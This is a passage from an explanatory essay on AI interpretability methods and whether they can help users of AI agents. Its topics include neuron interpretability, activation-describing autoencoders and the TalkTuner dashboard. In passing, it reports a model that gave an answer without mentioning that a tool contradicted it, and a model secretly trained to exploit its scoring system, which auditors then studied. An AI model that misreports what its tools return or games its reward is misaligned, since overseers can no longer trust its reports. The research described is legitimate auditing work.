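Researchers also need to check that a method doesn't find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which scientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against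 specific alternatives. A label such as "resident discount" would be more convincing if the same procedure did not produce equally good labels for a network with random weights.

### The return to neurons

Researchers developed SAEs largely because a model's individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons has to spread unrelated concepts across the same neurons.

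In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

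Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers might count that as one job with related examples or as several jobs.

Two other papers report similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In the same study, software agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate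 a neuron from random text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

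These findings make the parts of a model look easier to read, but a model has a great many of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In every family of conventional models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models knows whether the techniques work on those with unpublished designs.

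In the ticket agent, researchers might find clear neurons for "child", "discount" and "New England", but they would still have to work out how those neurons and thousands of others led to $25.95.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A label describes only one feature, but readers would often prefer a sentence about all the activations. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. A user could ask whether the model expects the visitors to be residents.

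Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the error between the two lists:

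‖h − R(V(h))‖²

V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. The researchers compare the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If the average guess has an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.3, the description accounts for 70% of the variation. Descriptions from the finished systems accounted for 60% to 80%.

Anthropic explains that the method counts a description as good if the model's activations can be accurately reconstructed from it, which does not guarantee that the description is true. The researchers therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse"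 or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this account. An action log could have shown that the report did not match the tool's output, but not why.

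This is close to what a user would want from an explanation of an agent's behaviour, because it gives a cause for one particular misreport. However, specialists had to choose where to look and confirm the result with another method.

The descriptions also include made-up details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a general theme were more often right than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims about the text.

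Specialists can allow for this by reading many descriptions and running other tests, but it would be a serious problem in a product. If the teacher read, "The model assumes this is a Boston school," they would know whether the school was in Boston, but not whether the model had assumed so or the verbaliser had made it up.

Asking a specific question can make the problem worse. For example, "Did the model assume the children were residents?" already suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested question-answering systems, simple changes of wording moved scores up or down by as much as 10%, and the systems sometimes confidently invented answers.

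### TalkTuner

The main attempt to show ordinary users a model's internals is TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the system, which is built on LLaMa2Chat-13B. The dashboard shows what the model appears to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

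Real conversations labeled with this information were hard to find, so the researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations by imaginary users. They added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the activations for the last token. Each probe separated one category, such as "older adult", from the others.

To let users change these inferences, the researchers trained a separate set of control probes at the end of the user's own last message. These supply a direction v, which the software adds to the activations:

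h′ = h + Nv

The researchers set N, the strength of the change, to 8 and changed ten of the model's layers while it wrote its answer. They tested each attribute with 30 questions, such as how to style hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then compared answers produced with opposite settings and tried to identify which setting had produced each answer.

| Attribute | Inferences correct in synthetic conversations | GPT-4 matched answers to settings |
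| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

The second column of percentages matters more for an explanation because it shows that the directions affect the model's answers. In one surprising example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

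On the dashboard, each attribute starts as "unknown" and then shows the most likely category with a percentage. Users can open an attribute to see the other categories. They can also pin a category at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the dashboard with controls for the third. Most were students or researchers, and all had a degree.

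After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though the sample is too small to say much about that difference. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check what the dashboard inferred about it.

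Participants said they wanted to see the model's inferences (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). Nearly half found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he moved his status setting towards low. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said, "It made me sad." Five people felt uncomfortable seeing the inferences, and seven worried about privacy.

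This is good evidence that people can understand a simple display of internals and use it to find behaviour they did not know about. The study didn't measure whether they made better plans or caught more mistakes. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had inferred who they were, which could mislead them, because a chatbot that infers someone's age correctly can still recommend a closed hotel.

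A dashboard that read "Visitors: New England residents" would be nearly ideal for the teacher, who could change it to "elsewhere" and see the total rise by $250. But TalkTuner works only for attributes its designers chose in advance and trained probes for, and residency was not one of them. A general agent would need probes for thousands of other assumptions, such as whether a traveller has a visa or a cook has an oven. If the teacher already suspected a problem, typing "The children live in Ohio" would be easier than using a dashboard.

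### Later interfaces

Newer interfaces apply a similar idea to a chatbot's personality. Their designers give a model two opposite instructions, such as "be empathetic" and "be cold", and use the difference in its activations as a direction for that trait. A circular chart shows how strongly a chatbot's activations point towards each trait. In a study with 80 people, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, and such a display might correct these errors.

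A randomised experiment with 246 people then compared a fixed chart, a chart that updated during the conversation, and no chart. Both charts made people better at predicting and judging the chatbot's traits, by about a third of a standard deviation, and less overconfident in their predictions. The updating chart worked better than the fixed one. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than TalkTuner's interviews, because people had to make judgements. However, they were judging the chatbot's manner, and an honest, friendly agent can still get facts wrong, such as the price of a ticket.

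Other interfaces let people explore a model's features directly. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented one for a small Llama model, but the company had withdrawn the demo by February 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released a public website where people can read descriptions of activations in several open models. These tools suit people who are curious about a model and have time to explore it, but the teacher only needs to check one total.

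### From one token to a whole run

An agent's run produces far more activations than a short chat. Suppose a run has 50 steps, the model writes 400 tokens at each step, and 100 features are active for each token:

50 × 400 × 100 = 2,000,000

That is two million feature activations at a single layer, excluding those for the web pages in the model's input. A person looking at one per second for 40 hours a week would need nearly 14 weeks to see them all. Descriptions in ordinary language would not shorten the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions can be almost 500 tokens long, so writing one for each of the 20,000 tokens could produce a text nearly 500 times as long as the run.

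Most of these activations have nothing to do with the ticket price, and software could ignore them if it had a way to identify the ones that matter. For example, it could start from the total and work backwards, or look only at the token where the agent first wrote $25.95.

Even at that one token, an attribution graph could miss the cause, because Ameisen and colleagues' method doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed little more than an active feature for option B leading to the answer B. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A graph for the ticket agent might similarly show only that the model wrote $25.95 because that number was on the page, which the teacher could already see.

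The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss cases where it matters that a feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. If an agent has a similar mechanism for asking the user a question, it may not have asked about residency because of inactive features that the graph doesn't show.

An agent's run is also harder to explain because it consists of many calls to the model. The price may enter the prompt in one call, go into a calculation in another, and reach the user in a third. An attribution graph covers one output token in one call, so to explain the total, researchers would have to connect several graphs through the text and tool results between them. If an explanation depended on ten connections, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right only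 about 60% of the time.

None of this makes the task impossible, but a complete account of even a modest run would be very long and uncertain. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully decomposing models into understandable parts, but now concentrates on problems it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

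### Would opening the model help the user?

In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl doubted that a student could do anything useful with knowledge of what activates neuron #2142. They wrote that even if researchers opened the black box, "we will not understand what we see."

That last claim now looks too strong. Specialists can describe many neurons in open models, change features with partly predictable results, and sometimes find out why a model ignored a tool. TalkTuner's participants learned something useful from internals without knowing what a probe was. Ehsan and Riedl themselves acknowledged that a visualisation or a written summary might make raw activations meaningful to ordinary people, and TalkTuner is an early example of this.

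Their doubt about what a user could do with the information is harder to dismiss. Even if neuron #2142 were clearly labelled "museum discounts", the teacher would not know whether the total was right. TalkTuner was useful because it translated activations into a statement about the user, who could tell whether it was true and change it. The better labels of 2026 make such translations easier, but they don't show which of thousands of active neurons a particular user needs to know about.

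One reply is that users do not have to read internals, because experts and software can do it for them. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Correcting a fault like this helps all users, including those who know nothing about model internals.

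Software can do some of this work too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. The agents found the underlying cause more often when they had descriptions of the model's activations. The descriptions gave no such advantage when the agents could search just the training data that described those flaws, where an ordinary search worked well. SAEs did not reliably help. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in open models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than conventional classifiers trained on labelled examples.

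These comparisons matter for the teacher because a simple program that lists the other prices on the ticket page may work just as well as reading the model's internals. Internals would be more valuable when the agent's choice leaves no sign in the log. Such cases may become more common, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

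A translated explanation would also have to be reliable enough to show to someone who can't check it. An uncertain reading is safer to use for a question than for a statement about causes. If software found a strong "resident" feature, it could display the question, "Do the children live in New England?" If the reading was wrong, the teacher would lose a few seconds answering. If the software instead displayed, "The agent used the resident price because it assumed you were local," a wrong reading would give the teacher a false explanation that appeared to come from inside the model.

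No experiment has yet shown that people using an agent catch more of its mistakes when they can see its internals. A fair test would compare a warning based on activations with one based only on the request and the action log, since both could contain the same sentence about New England. If teachers caught as many mistakes with either warning, there would be little reason to give them the one based on activations, which is more complicated.

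Even with better methods, outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models. A company could read the activations itself and send users only the translation, without releasing the model. Users would then depend on the company to decide which assumptions to mention, and independent researchers could not check its explanations against the activations.
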